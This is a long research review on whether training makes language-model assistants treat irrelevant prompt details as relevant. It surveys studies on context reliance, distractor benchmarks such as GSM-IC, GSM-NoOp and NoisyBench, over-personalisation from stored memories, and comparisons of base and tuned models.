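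Checklist training can also make a model pay closer attention to details that matter. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* reports its largest improvement on requests that narrow an open question, for instance by asking the model to consider inflation when discussing interest rates. The model met every requirement in 66.4% of these requests, up from 60.0%. The paper suggests that the training encourages models to attend to the full instruction, but the study didn't test what happens when part of the instruction doesn't matter.

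Rubrics can also penalise faults that an outcome reward does not. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics for mathematics that penalise spurious reasoning steps even when the final answer is right. A similar item could penalise a solution for using an irrelevant number or a reply for mentioning Leeds.

### What people and reward models prefer

Preference training could encourage assistants to assume that every detail in a prompt matters, even without a written rule that replies must mention a detail. This could happen if annotators tended to choose replies that mention the detail because those replies seem more attentive.

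There is little evidence that people choose this way, and one study suggests the opposite. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), 87 people compared replies to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. One reply in each pair came from a model that could see stored facts about the person, and the other came from the same model without them. When the model was told to use these memories where relevant, people preferred the reply with memories in 38.7% of comparisons and the one without in 41.9%. When it was told to use personal information whenever possible, the figures were 34.6% and 49.3%.

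Automated judges favoured personal details more than people did. On 291 pairs where people had a clear preference, people chose the reply with memories 45.0% of the time. GPT-5.2, acting as a judge, chose it 67.2% of the time, and Skywork-Reward-V2, a published reward model, chose it 81.1%. Both automated judges could see the memories as well as the question.

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) documents that reward models often favour long replies, lists and technical vocabulary. Replies that mention personal details could benefit simply by being longer. But length can't fully explain Skywork's choices, because when the researchers removed the memories from its input and kept the replies the same, it mostly chose the replies written without memories.

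The reward model, Skywork, may itself have a presumption of relevance, treating the memories as relevant because they were in its prompt. Alternatively, personal references may have looked unfounded to it once the facts behind them were no longer in its prompt. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The comparisons were also unusual. A search program picked nine memories similar to each question, and the researchers kept the pairs in which memories made the most difference to the reply. A typical stray remark is less closely related to the question and might change the reply much less. Participants also judged replies to their own questions, whereas annotators in preference training often judge replies to other people's. An annotator may like a reference to a move to Leeds that the person who asked the question would find unwelcome.

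The claim that human preferences teach assistants to use every detail is therefore conjecture. The evidence that automated judges teach this is somewhat stronger, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* only had them choose between finished replies. No one appears to have trained an assistant on such choices and measured whether it then mentions irrelevant details more often.

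## Evidence that fine-tuning can weaken the use of context

Several experiments found that fine-tuning can make models rely less on the text that users supply. If fine-tuning taught assistants to use everything in a prompt, it should make them rely on that text more. Most of the experiments measure context reliance, which is whether a model answers from the supplied text when that text contradicts what the model learned in training, so they test the argument about irrelevant details only indirectly.

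### A rise and then a fall

In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) trained three base models, each with about 7 billion parameters, on the public instruction sets TULU, UltraChat and Alpaca. At intervals during training, they tested the models with text that contradicted what they had learned in pretraining. One test used biographies of 500 real people with some details swapped, and another had 400 questions about invented world events. A third asked the models to change the ending of a familiar quotation, such as by completing "Absence makes the heart grow" with "heavy".

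Llama2-7B's reliance on the supplied text rose from about 30% to 60% early in training and then fell to about 35%. On the invented events, it rose from 40% to almost 90% during training on TULU, then gradually declined. The researchers call this pattern *context-parametric inversion*, because the model goes back to using the knowledge stored in its parameters.

Overfitting is an unlikely explanation for the fall in the use of context. The peak often came well before the end of the first pass through the data, and scores on standard tests, including SQuAD's reading-comprehension questions, kept rising long afterwards. Telling the model to prioritize the context didn't prevent the fall.

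A model that goes from 30% to 60% to 35% still ends slightly above where it started, so most of what it loses is what it had gained earlier in fine-tuning. The first version of the paper was subtitled "Why Instruction Finetuning Can Worsen Context Reliance". Goyal and colleagues changed "Can Worsen" to "May Not Actually Improve" when they published it at a conference in 2025.

### Why the later examples pull the other way

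The proposed explanation depends on a difference between training examples. Some are *context-critical*, meaning the model can't answer without the context, as when it is asked to rank football players using a table of scores. In others, the context repeats something the model already knows. For example, a model given an overview of Lionel Messi's career and asked which country he plays for can answer from memory.

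With a loss of −log p, where p is the probability of the right answer, each example pushes up the right answer's score with a strength of 1 − p. Suppose p starts at 0.2 for examples that need the context and 0.8 for those with known facts. The pushes are 0.8 and 0.2, so the first kind dominates and the model learns to use the context. Later, p might be 0.98 and 0.9, which makes the pushes 0.02 and 0.1, so the examples with known facts dominate. Memory predicts their answers better than the context does, so the model can lower its loss further by going back to memory. Training doesn't penalise this, because both sources give the same answer on those examples.

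Goyal and colleagues prove a version of this for a very small network with one layer, which reads inputs such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". They track the network's *attention*, the weights with which it draws on each earlier token when predicting the next one. Their measure of context reliance on a conflicting example is

M = P(context's answer) / (P(context's answer) + P(memory's answer)).

Under simplifying assumptions, including that at least half of the examples are context-critical, M rises after the first training step and falls after the second. Adding questions without context, which the network can answer only from memory, pushes it further towards relying on memory. In a full-sized Llama model, average attention to the context also rose and then fell, though the researchers don't claim that this caused the change in its answers.

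The researchers also tested simpler explanations, mostly by training Llama2-7B on altered versions of Alpaca. One was that the model had memorised facts during fine-tuning that contradicted the test passages. To check this, they removed the examples that name countries or capitals, about 5% of Alpaca, and then tested the model with passages that gave false capitals, such as Lyon for France. The model's reliance on the passages still rose and then fell during fine-tuning.

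A shortage of training examples with context doesn't seem to explain the fall in context use. Only about 30% of Alpaca's examples contain context, but training on those alone didn't prevent the fall, and neither did training on SQuAD.

The researchers then removed the quarter of examples whose answers were easiest to predict without the context. After fine-tuning on the rest, reliance on context barely dropped, and the same filter worked on SQuAD. Having less data can't explain the difference, because the set containing only examples with context was also much smaller than Alpaca and still produced the drop. This is good evidence that redundant context caused it.

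Adding examples whose context contradicts known facts also helped, but only on some tests. When these examples made up 10% of Alpaca, the model relied more on the altered biographies, which resembled them, but did no better on the quotations. Its accuracy on SQuAD fell from 76% to 62%.

The inversion may not occur with every model and dataset. In *Emergence of Context Characteristics Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (2026), Wangsajaya, Yu and Augenstein fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on newer data and tested it on conflicts from Goyal and colleagues' collection. The model's accuracy stayed at roughly 80% to 90% throughout supervised fine-tuning and DPO. They saved the model only every 1,000 steps, so they could have missed an early peak, but a later fall as large as Llama2-7B's should have been visible.

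The kind of context that models followed did change during supervised fine-tuning. They became more likely to follow text that was short, fluent and similar in wording to the question. Wangsajaya and colleagues conclude that models use these features as a shortcut instead of assessing relevance. This conclusion goes somewhat beyond their evidence, because in two of their three test sets every context addressed the question. If they are right, though, an extra number in a word problem would look relevant to a model, since it usually comes in a short, fluent clause about the same people and objects as the question.

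### A hidden sentence and the chat template

Before an assistant reads a request, software puts it into a *chat template*, which adds markers showing where the user's and assistant's turns begin. Wang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *On the loss of context-awareness in general instruction fine-tuning*, found that these markers can make a model worse at finding information in the user's text. They hid a sentence about eating a sandwich in Dolores Park inside long, irrelevant passages, and compared eight open assistants with their base models.

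Most of the assistants missed more of the sentence's keywords than their base models did. Without the template that marks text as a user's, they did much better, and some beat their base models. Llama-2-13B-Chat, for example, recovered 92.1% of the keywords with the template and 95.8% without it. The assistants therefore still had the ability, but fine-tuning had made them use it less when the text was marked as a user's.

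The template also shifted attention from the user's text to the assistant's own words. When the researchers artificially raised attention to the user's text, Llama-2-13B-Chat's score rose to 93.8%, so the shift seems to account for only part of the loss.

Wang and colleagues trace the bias to training examples whose responses hardly depend on what the user wrote. To find out how common these are, they scored each response from 0 to 1 by the average attention from its tokens to the user's messages. They counted an instruction as context-dependent if its response scored above a threshold, usually 0.6.

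They then tried a remedy that left the mix of examples unchanged, attaching a special marker to every context-dependent instruction in training and to every prompt in testing. The table gives the share of context-dependent instructions in three common datasets and the share of keywords that Llama-2-7B recovered after training on each.

| Training set | Context-dependent, threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.6 | Threshold 0.8 | Keywords recovered, ordinary training | Keywords recovered, added marker |
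| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ShareGPT | 14% | 10% | 4% | 33.8% | 70.1% |
| UltraChat | 22% | 18% | 11% | 98.5% | 97.3% |
| WizardLM | 34% | 23% | 6% | 73.8% | 92.5% |

The marker more than doubled the score after training on ShareGPT. It also raised accuracy on SQuAD for all nine combinations of model and dataset, by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points. These results fit the earlier suggestion that a model can learn different base rates for prompts it can tell apart. But the marked examples may differ from the rest in other ways, such as style, and the model could have learned those differences too. After training on ShareGPT with the marker, Llama-2-7B's score on a general test of its replies fell from 6.5 to 5.7 out of 10.

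The rarity of context-dependent instructions doesn't fully explain the loss. WizardLM has a larger share of these instructions than UltraChat at the usual threshold, yet Llama-2-7B did worse after training on WizardLM, even with shorter test passages.

These percentages also come from the attention patterns of a model with only 1.1 billion parameters, and they don't count unneeded facts. When a model writes a long reply to a one-line question, it may attend mostly to the reply itself even if every word of the question mattered. The percentages do suggest that in most of these examples the model writes its reply largely from what it already knows, unlike in word problems where every number is needed.

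### Training with and without supporting text

Lee, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *Instruction Tuning with and without Context*, trained two copies of each of three base models on the same 29,000 instructions and responses. For one copy, they inserted passages that supported the response and excluded the passages' tokens from the loss. They then tested both copies on 11 collections of questions with supporting text.

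| Base model | Average, trained without passages | Average, trained with passages | Conflicts with memory, trained without | Conflicts with memory, trained with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 2 7B | 52.9% | 59.2% | 54.1% | 75.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.7% | 61.5% | 60.7% | 72.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 60.2% | 66.5% | 58.2% | 71.0% |

Scores rose by 5.5 points on average, and by much more on a test where the text contradicted what the models had learned (the last two columns). Not every score rose, however. On one of the 11 collections, for instance, Llama 2 7B's score fell from 69.8% to 60.2%.

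The researchers also measured which part of the input got the most attention as Llama 3.1 8B generated each token. In the copy trained with passages, the supplied text got the most attention for 60.6% of tokens. The figure was 23.6% in the copy trained without passages, which attended more to its own earlier words. The copy trained with passages did worse when the test questions came without any text, so it had learned to depend on the passages.

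In another experiment, they kept the number of training examples fixed and raised the share with passages from 0% to 100% in steps of 25 points. As the share rose, accuracy generally improved on questions with a passage and declined slightly on questions without one. The best balance came when about half the examples had passages. This is direct evidence that the mix of training data affects how much a model uses the context. Too much training on supplied text may also weaken other abilities. In *Dancing in Chains* (2024), fine-tuning an assistant on tasks that depend on supplied text made it more faithful to the text but lowered its instruction-following score by 37.9%.

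Lee and colleagues kept only training examples with relevant passages, so nothing in the training taught their models to ignore a passage. The researchers leave irrelevant context to future work, but in a related additional test they gave the two copies of Llama 3.1 8B up to 20 search results per question. The copy trained with passages stayed ahead, but its lead shrank as the number of results grew. The researchers suggest that its reliance on context made it more easily misled by irrelevant results.

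The argument about training tasks predicts this result. The evidence is thin, though, because the search results mixed useful passages with useless ones and there was no copy of the model trained on irrelevant passages to compare it with. The result also seems to conflict with *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch*, in which models trained only on relevant documents coped well with documents from an unrelated field. But search results are about the subject of the question, so they are harder to ignore than unrelated documents.

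### Ignoring a passage and using every detail

When a model doesn't follow the context, it may be treating the context as false rather than irrelevant. In *Rewired or Gated?*, Pandere, Ranka and colleagues (2026) gave three base models and their instruction-tuned versions false statements, such as that Lionel Messi plays basketball. The base version of Llama-3.2-3B followed a single false sentence 67.5% of the time, and the tuned version did so 26.3% of the time. When the researchers expanded the sentence into a coherent passage, with details such as Messi's selection by an NBA team, the rates rose to 98.3% and 95.4%. The results for the other two models were similar.

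In *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, Du, Wastl and colleagues (2026) analysed 16 models and found that tuned versions generally accepted users' false statements less often than base models did. The main exception was Qwen3-8B, whose tuned version accepted them 18.1% more often.

Tuning seems to change how much a model relies on context by adjusting abilities it already has. Pandere and colleagues found that mostly the same attention heads (the components that set the attention weights) determined whether the model used the text or its memory before and after tuning. *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) identified a pattern of internal activity linked to context use before any of the study's training runs. Strengthening this pattern made the starting model use the context more, and the researchers could also use the pattern to suppress gains from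 later training. If tuning mostly strengthens or weakens existing abilities, different training data could plausibly make the same model rely on context more or less.

Unlike distractors, the redundant facts behind the inversion are relevant to the question. A model can ignore a summary of Messi's career, for example, and still answer correctly because it has already learned the answer. A dataset with many redundant facts and few distractors could therefore teach a model to neglect passages without ever penalising it for using an irrelevant number.

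The inversion still supports the third step of the argument, that training seldom penalises a model for using everything in the prompt. It arose from training examples on which a good habit and a bad one produce the same response, as they also do on word problems that need all their numbers. It adds evidence that an unpenalised habit can grow during training if it is the easier way to lower the loss. But the habit that grew was answering from memory. Together with the assistants that missed the hidden sentence, this counts against any simple claim that fine-tuning makes models use everything in the prompt.

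Training tasks could still teach assistants to assume that a detail matters when the model hasn't already learned it. Llama2-7B had learned which country Messi plays for before it was given the question, but a model can't learn that a particular dental hygienist has two cats until she mentions them. Fine-tuning that reduced reliance on passages about known facts might therefore not reduce the use of personal details. None of these experiments tested this, because none added an irrelevant personal detail to a request and checked whether the reply mentioned it.

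## Whether tuned assistants are misled more than base models

If training tasks teach assistants to assume every detail in a prompt matters, irrelevant details should mislead an assistant more than the base model it came from. Testing this requires measuring how much such details affect the same model before and after *tuning*, meaning any of the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Researchers have often measured the effect on assistants, and the results depend heavily on which details they add. They have measured the effect on base models less often and less cleanly.

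### Irrelevant remarks in word problems

The best-known early test is GSM-IC, from *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*. It contains many versions of 100 GSM8K problems, and each version has one irrelevant sentence added. One problem asks how many more tickets Jeanne needs for three fairground rides, and the added sentence is that her neighbour rides 8 kilometres to the bus station every day. The researchers checked by hand that no added sentence changed the solution.

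OpenAI's code-davinci-002, reasoning step by step, solved 95.0% of the 100 original problems but only 72.4% of a sample of 4,000 versions with an irrelevant sentence added. It solved every sampled version of only 6 problems. Accuracy was lower when the added sentence was on the problem's topic (63.1%) than when it was off-topic (80.7%). Telling the model to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised its overall score to 77.8%. The model may therefore have made some of its errors because it assumed the added sentence mattered, but most of the drop in accuracy remained even with the instruction.

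GSM-NoOp, the 2024 test in *GSM-Symbolic* that includes the kiwi problem, uses remarks that look more relevant. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% to 63.1%, and the much smaller Phi-3-mini's fell from 80.7% to 18.0%. The most robust model, OpenAI's o1-preview, fell from 92.7% to 77.4%. Showing the models eight worked solutions to the same question, with different numbers and no added remark, did little to help the stronger models, though some weaker ones improved a lot.

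Not all of these remarks are clearly irrelevant. In one problem, someone buys ten loaves at $9 each and ten muffins at $3 each, and the question is how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The expected answer is $60. Both o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini left out the donated items and answered $39. This is wrong, but the donation is worded as a condition of the question, and some people would probably make the same mistake.

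### A re-run in 2026

In March 2026, researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its GSM-NoOp problems, so the researchers had Claude Opus 4.6 write an irrelevant remark containing a number for each of 1,000 problems, using three published examples as a guide. Accuracy on the 945 usable problems dropped by almost the same amount as in 2024.

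The team then had two models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, label each remark as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. GPT-5.5 labeled only 117 of the 945 (12.4%) truly irrelevant. On those 117, the three models scored 0 to 2 percentage points lower than on problems without remarks, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

This is good evidence against the idea that models use any irrelevant number in a calculation. For example, they ignored a discount that applied only to larger orders and a remark that some of the boys in a problem were siblings of some of the girls. But the test could have missed a small effect, because with 117 problems and an accuracy of about 95%, the margin of error is roughly four points either way.

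The team concluded that the models reasonably inferred that the questioner was unlikely to make a remark that didn't matter. That inference is the presumption of relevance, so the re-run suggests that these models still have the habit but apply it only to remarks that could plausibly affect the answer. Whether people would make the same inference is a separate question.

### What the audit may have removed

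The audit could be circular, because the auditing model may also treat every detail as relevant. If it does, it will label irrelevant remarks "ambiguous" because it can generate a possible use for them, and the filter will discard the problems that best reveal this tendency.

The team's published examples give some reason for concern. One rejected remark, that officials had reclassified three of a player's baskets as two-pointers, could clearly change a points total. Two other rejected remarks were that bags held 8 kg last season and that some items were on sale for €12 last month. These two look much like a remark that the audit kept in a problem about a later period: Luis took three unpaid days off in February. A careful reader would probably dismiss all three remarks about the past.

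The two auditors also agreed poorly, with a kappa of 0.32 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement). Claude Opus 4.6 was more lenient than GPT-5.5 and kept 36% of the remarks, or about 340. The models lost no detectable accuracy on this larger set either, which means many of the problems that GPT-5.5 discarded had not misled them.

That makes circularity less likely but doesn't exclude it, since Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the remarks and was also one of the models tested. Suppose that 640 of the 945 remarks were truly irrelevant, and that the auditor and a tested model both wrongly judged the same 300 of them relevant. The audit would keep the other 340, and the model would show no drop on those, even though it had misjudged nearly half of the irrelevant remarks. If it handled everything else as the answer key expected, its accuracy on all 945 problems would fall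 by 32 points, as GPT-4o's did in 2024. The published results fit this scenario about as well as they fit the team's explanation.

Researchers could check that a remark is irrelevant by giving each problem to two groups of people, including the remark for only one group, and keeping it only if the answers stay the same. A simpler option is to run GSM-IC on current assistants, because its added remarks are clearly irrelevant, such as a neighbour's ride to the bus station in a problem about the price of fairground tickets.

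### Unrelated documents and chats

Distractors in ordinary use are often much longer than one sentence. In January 2026, Lee and colleagues, who created the NoisyInstruct training set, also published a test called NoisyBench. It combines eleven existing tests of question answering, reasoning, alignment and tool use, with 2,766 examples in each of four settings. One setting has no distractor, and the others add an unrelated document, an unrelated chat or a hard negative, the same three kinds as in NoisyInstruct.

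| Model | No distractor | Unrelated document | Unrelated chat | Hard negative |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.8 | 70.8 | 62.5 | 48.0 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 70.6 | 65.2 | 56.9 | 45.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 72.4 | 54.1 | 59.4 | 47.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 72.0 | 61.1 | 54.9 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 58.8 | 49.9 | 49.3 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 58.4 | 45.2 | 46.5 | 32.7 |
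| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 32.4 | 11.6 | 23.0 | 6.3 |

Every model's average score fell in every setting, and it fell most with hard negatives, which are texts written to look useful. These drops are also the hardest to interpret, because a hard negative may contain a plausible wrong answer, and a model that adopts it is showing reliance on context as much as a presumption of relevance. Unrelated documents and chats contain no answer to adopt, so Gemini-2.5-Pro's drops of 9% and 20% are a better measure of distractibility. Even these drops don't show that the model presumed the extra text was relevant. After an unrelated chat, for instance, it may have been less able to tell which request to answer.

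The averages are harmonic means, which weight the lowest scores heavily. The largest drop, 81% for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B with hard negatives, comes mostly from one customer-service test on which its score fell from 10.2 to 0.8. With an ordinary average, the drop would be 45%.

Lee and colleagues also write that random distractors greatly worsened results on BBQ, a test of social bias, citing falls from 94.0% to 60.5% for Gemini-2.5-Pro and from 93.0% to 33.7% for DeepSeek-R1. However, their own table lists those lower scores under hard negatives, which are distractors tailored to the question. With unrelated documents the two models scored 90.0% and 87.0%, and with unrelated chats 84.0% and 85.0%. Random text therefore lowered the scores by 4 to 10 points, compared with 34 and 59 points for hard negatives.

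### Stored facts in unrelated answers

Word problems and random documents are very different from the dental hygienist's question about an egg. The tests closest to her case involve assistants with a memory, which store facts about a user and insert them into later prompts. Researchers call it *over-personalisation* when an assistant uses such facts where they don't belong.

In the *OP-Bench* experiments, models gave more attention to the stored facts than to the user's question on every task, even after an adjustment for length. The memory software was partly responsible, because it retrieved many entries, most of them only distantly related, even when a question had nothing to do with earlier conversations. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) describes the same weakness in systems that retrieve memories by similarity, and introduces a test of when an assistant should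 use or ignore a stored preference.

Another test, PersistBench, measures *cross-domain leakage*, in which a fact from one part of a user's life affects an answer about another. Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) ran it on seven models in *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*. They compared the usual unstructured list of memories with layouts that group the same facts by area of life. The best layout reduced leakage by 8.8% on average. Most of the leakage remained, but the way a prompt presents a fact does affect whether a model uses it.

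These tests show that assistants bring personal facts into unrelated answers, but they may overstate how often an assistant would do this with a stray remark. A list of facts about the user looks more like a request to personalise than a passing mention of two cats does. The tests also can't show whether tuning created the habit, because they compare assistants and memory systems only with one another.

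### Base models are easy to distract

Base models do badly with distractors too. In *The Intrusion Pathway*, Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave four base models questions with the text needed to answer them, then added unneeded text. They added as many as eight Wikipedia paragraphs to the two needed for HotpotQA, and as many as four abstracts to the one needed for PubMedQA, a set of medical research questions.

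| Base model | HotpotQA, needed text only | HotpotQA, eight extra paragraphs | PubMedQA, needed text only | PubMedQA, four extra abstracts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68% | 18% | 82% | 60% |
| Mistral-7B | 72% | 24% | 86% | 58% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72% | 22% | 74% | 44% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 42% | 18% | 62% | 60% |

All these scores are even percentages, which suggests each comes from only 50 questions, but most of the drops are too large to be due to chance. On GSM-IC, Mistral-7B fell from 66% to 38% and Llama-3.1-8B from 64% to 47%.

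Some of this distractibility could still come from the exercises in base models' own training. Pythia is a useful check because its training text dates from 2020, before developers commonly added assistant-style tasks. Pythia lost more than half of its accuracy on HotpotQA but almost none on PubMedQA.

Part of the cause seems to be a basic feature of how these models process text. Putting "Computers are useful" before "The capital of Germany is" lowered a model's score for "Berlin", although the added sentence doesn't mention Germany or suggest another city. Kukreja and colleagues traced some of this interference to a small set of attention heads. When irrelevant text is present, these heads attend to it and draw less support for the right answer from the question. Blocking about ten heads, roughly 1% of the total, from attending to the added text restored 57% of the lost accuracy on average.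 This interference can occur even if a model has learned nothing about why people include facts in prompts.

The same heads appear to matter after tuning. The researchers ranked the heads of Llama-3.1-8B and its tuned version by how strongly they showed this pattern. The rankings were very similar (a correlation of 0.92), and 13 heads were in the top twenty for both models. But the researchers didn't report how much distractors lowered the tuned version's accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show which model was misled more.

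Training data can also make a base model harder to distract. In the Yandex test described in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base*, irrelevant documents cut the model's scores by 30% to 40%. After the model was trained on question-and-answer examples that included irrelevant context, the drop was 10%. This supports the claim that the share of distractors in training matters, but the model had not yet been tuned as an assistant.

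### The same model before and after tuning

The word-problem tests contain a few usable pairs of base and tuned models. OpenAI used reinforcement learning from human preferences to develop text-davinci-003 from the same line of models as code-davinci-002. GSM-IC has results for both, with one prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning and another that asked the model to break the problem into smaller questions first. GSM-NoOp has two pairs from Mistral. The percentages in brackets show how much of its original accuracy each model kept.

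| Test | Models | Before tuning | After tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM-IC, step by step | code-davinci-002, text-davinci-003 | 95.0% → 72.4% (76%) | 80.0% → 68.4% (85%) |
| GSM-IC, smaller questions | same | 94.0% → 77.5% (82%) | 81.0% → 76.3% (94%) |
| GSM-NoOp | Mistral 7B v0.1 | 41.1% → 16.2% (39%) | 30.5% → 10.1% (33%) |
| GSM-NoOp | Mistral 7B v0.3 | 40.0% → 16.7% (42%) | 50.0% → 15.9% (32%) |

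The tuned OpenAI model kept more of its accuracy than the untuned one, but the tuned Mistral models kept less. Neither result is firm. GSM-IC included only problems that at least one prompting method had solved. If the designers used code-davinci-002 to select them, its score of 95.0% was partly luck, and some of its later drop in accuracy would have happened without any distractor. The tuned OpenAI model was also less consistent on one measure. When prompted to break problems into smaller questions, it solved only 5 of the 100 problems regardless of which sentence was added, compared with 18 for the untuned model.

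In the first Mistral pair, which model was misled more depends on the measure. The base model's score fell by more percentage points (24.9 against 20.4), but the tuned model lost a larger share of its original score.

Five more pairs in GSM-NoOp are unusable because the base and tuned models in each have exactly the same score and standard deviation without the added remark. Two different models would almost never match so closely, so someone most likely copied rows of the table.

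A more recent comparison favours the tuned models. *Sentence-Level Contextual Entrainment in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how models are swayed by a sentence merely because it came earlier in the prompt. In three model families, an added sentence lowered performance on factual questions by 25.5%, 31.9% and 13.5% for the base models, and by 15.3%, 9.5% and 4.5% for the tuned versions. On questions about opinions, tuning helped in some families and hurt in others. The added sentences included both true and false statements, so this is partly a test of context reliance. The smaller losses fit the earlier finding that tuned models accept false statements less readily.

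### Two comparisons that favour base models

*A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) compared four base models with their tuned versions on questions accompanied by one to ten search results. The base models did 20% better on average. Given ten search results per question, Llama 2 7B correctly answered 63.9% of quiz questions from TriviaQA, and its chat version answered 49.0%.

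In one example, the models were asked who played the Penguin in the *Batman* television series and given a document about the film *Batman Returns*. The document named both Burgess Meredith, who played the part on television, and Danny DeVito, for whom the writer had created the film role. The base model answered Meredith, but the chat version answered DeVito, possibly because his name was prominent, though irrelevant to the question.

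The overall gap has other explanations, however. For one of the two question sets, the researchers cut off replies after 15 tokens, and tuned models often used those tokens for an introduction. Given ten documents, Llama 2's chat version scored 1.5% on that set with its usual chat template and 21.1% without it. The researchers also instructed models to reply "NO-RES" if the documents lacked the answer. Base models seldom did so and sometimes got credit for answering correctly from memory. They still scored higher when the researchers removed that instruction, but the test still measured obedience, brevity and memory as well as resistance to distraction.

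The change in scores as the researchers added documents is more informative than the gap. If tuned models were easier to distract, extra search results should have helped them less. Going from one document to ten raised Llama 2's TriviaQA score by 16 points for the chat version and 8 for the base model. For Mistral 7B the gains were 12 and 7 points, and for Falcon 7B they were about equal. More documents also make it more likely that one contains the answer, so this isn't a clean measure of distraction, but it gives no sign that tuning made these models more vulnerable.

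*Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?* (Munjal, Christophe and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models with up to a trillion parameters. One of the tests, MedCalc, asks for a medical calculation based on a patient's notes, which usually contain far more than the few values needed. The base version did better than the tuned one in six of the eight pairs reported. For Kimi-K2, the largest model, the base version scored 76.2% and the tuned version 70.1%.

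That looks like the result the argument predicts, but the researchers tested the two groups differently. They counted a problem as solved if any of 20 attempts was right. They made each base model begin its attempts with different tokens, while the tuned models answered 20 times without this change. Varied attempts are more likely to include a right answer, so this method favours the base models. The base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B also have identical scores in six of the seven MedCalc categories, which suggests an error in the table. The two largest gaps between base and tuned versions are for these models.

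The gap also depended heavily on prompt format. On GSM8K, the tuned Llama3-70B scored 32.7 points below its base version without worked examples in the prompt, but only 4 points below with eight. Munjal and colleagues do not say what in the tuning caused the differences. They also did not remove the unneeded details from the patients' notes, so the lower scores could reflect weaker arithmetic or medical knowledge.

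### Training models to reason at length

The clearest evidence that a later stage of training makes models easier to distract comes from models that read images. In *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) added true but irrelevant information to the pictures in 506 questions, most of them about mathematics, charts or other material that requires reasoning. People checked every picture to make sure the addition left the answer unchanged, so this test avoids the weakness of an audit by models.

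The researchers compared Qwen2.5-VL-7B with five models that other teams had built from it by training it to reason at length. The original model's accuracy fell by 6.3 points, from 80.0% to 73.7%, while the five reasoning models lost between 8.1 and 12.8 points. In a second family, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.2 points and its reasoning version lost 4.0. The reasoning models did no worse than the originals when the same pictures were damaged by blur, noise and the like, so they had not become less robust in general.

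Their replies suggest that they treated the additions as evidence. Qwen2.5-VL-7B mentioned the irrelevant information in 13.7% of its correct answers and 33.8% of its wrong ones. Wrong answers that mentioned it made up 8.9% of all answers for the original model and 9.9% to 15.2% for its descendants. Longer replies have more room to mention irrelevant information, but length alone wouldn't explain the lower accuracy.

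Sun and colleagues call the original models "base" models, but both were already assistants, so the experiment compares assistants before and after reasoning training. It doesn't show the effect of first turning base models into assistants. The result is consistent with the argument about training tasks, since reasoning training relies heavily on exercises with checkable answers, but the researchers didn't examine how many of those exercises contained distractors. Reasoning itself could also be the cause, because a model that writes more has more chances to pick up something irrelevant.

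Lee and colleagues likewise found that, with distractors present, accuracy fell as models wrote longer reasoning, although harder problems may also lead models to write more. By contrast, letting a Qwen3 model reason before answering made it much less likely to call an unsuitable tool. Reasoning may help when the model has to judge whether one tool fits, and hurt when it has to work out for itself what matters in a crowded picture.

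### A cleaner comparison

A fair test could use the saved versions of Olmo 3. Each version would attempt the same problems with the same worked examples, once without the chat template and once with it, to show any effect of format. The length limit would have to be high enough for a wordy reply to reach its answer.

Each problem would come in three forms: the original, one with an irrelevant fact, and one that restates a needed fact in about the same number of words. The third form is a control, because models sometimes change their answers when the wording changes at all. For each version, researchers would take the problems it solved in the original form and record what share it still solved in the other two. The effect of tuning on distractibility is then

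(share kept with restatement − share kept with irrelevant fact) after tuning − the same difference before tuning.

A positive result would mean tuning had made the model easier to distract. People would have to confirm that each added fact was irrelevant, and the problems should range from arithmetic to everyday questions with a stray personal detail. For the everyday questions, judges would also need to record whether the reply used the detail. The test would need many more problems than most of the comparisons above. It would take about 900 problems to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a model that keeps 80% of its correct answers and one that keeps 85%.

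If the effect first appeared with supervised fine-tuning, researchers could repeat that stage from the same starting point, adding distractors to the prompts but keeping the target responses the same. They could then see whether the effect shrank.

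## Other explanations of the same behaviour

An assistant might treat every detail as relevant even if its training tasks had been full of irrelevant details. It could have learned the habit earlier, from ordinary writing. The way language models process text could also let any word in a prompt affect the reply. Or the assistant could be right that people usually mention things for a reason.

### What ordinary writing teaches

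The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people in conversation follow a cooperative principle, which is to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires. He divided this into more specific rules called maxims. The maxims of quantity are to give as much information as is required and no more. The maxim of relation is "Be relevant". The others concern truth and clarity.

In an example from Davies (2000), someone asks whether there is another pint of milk and gets the reply "I'm going to the supermarket in five minutes". The reply doesn't mention milk, but the listener assumes it is relevant and concludes that the milk has run out and more is coming. Linguists call this kind of unstated conclusion an *implicature*.

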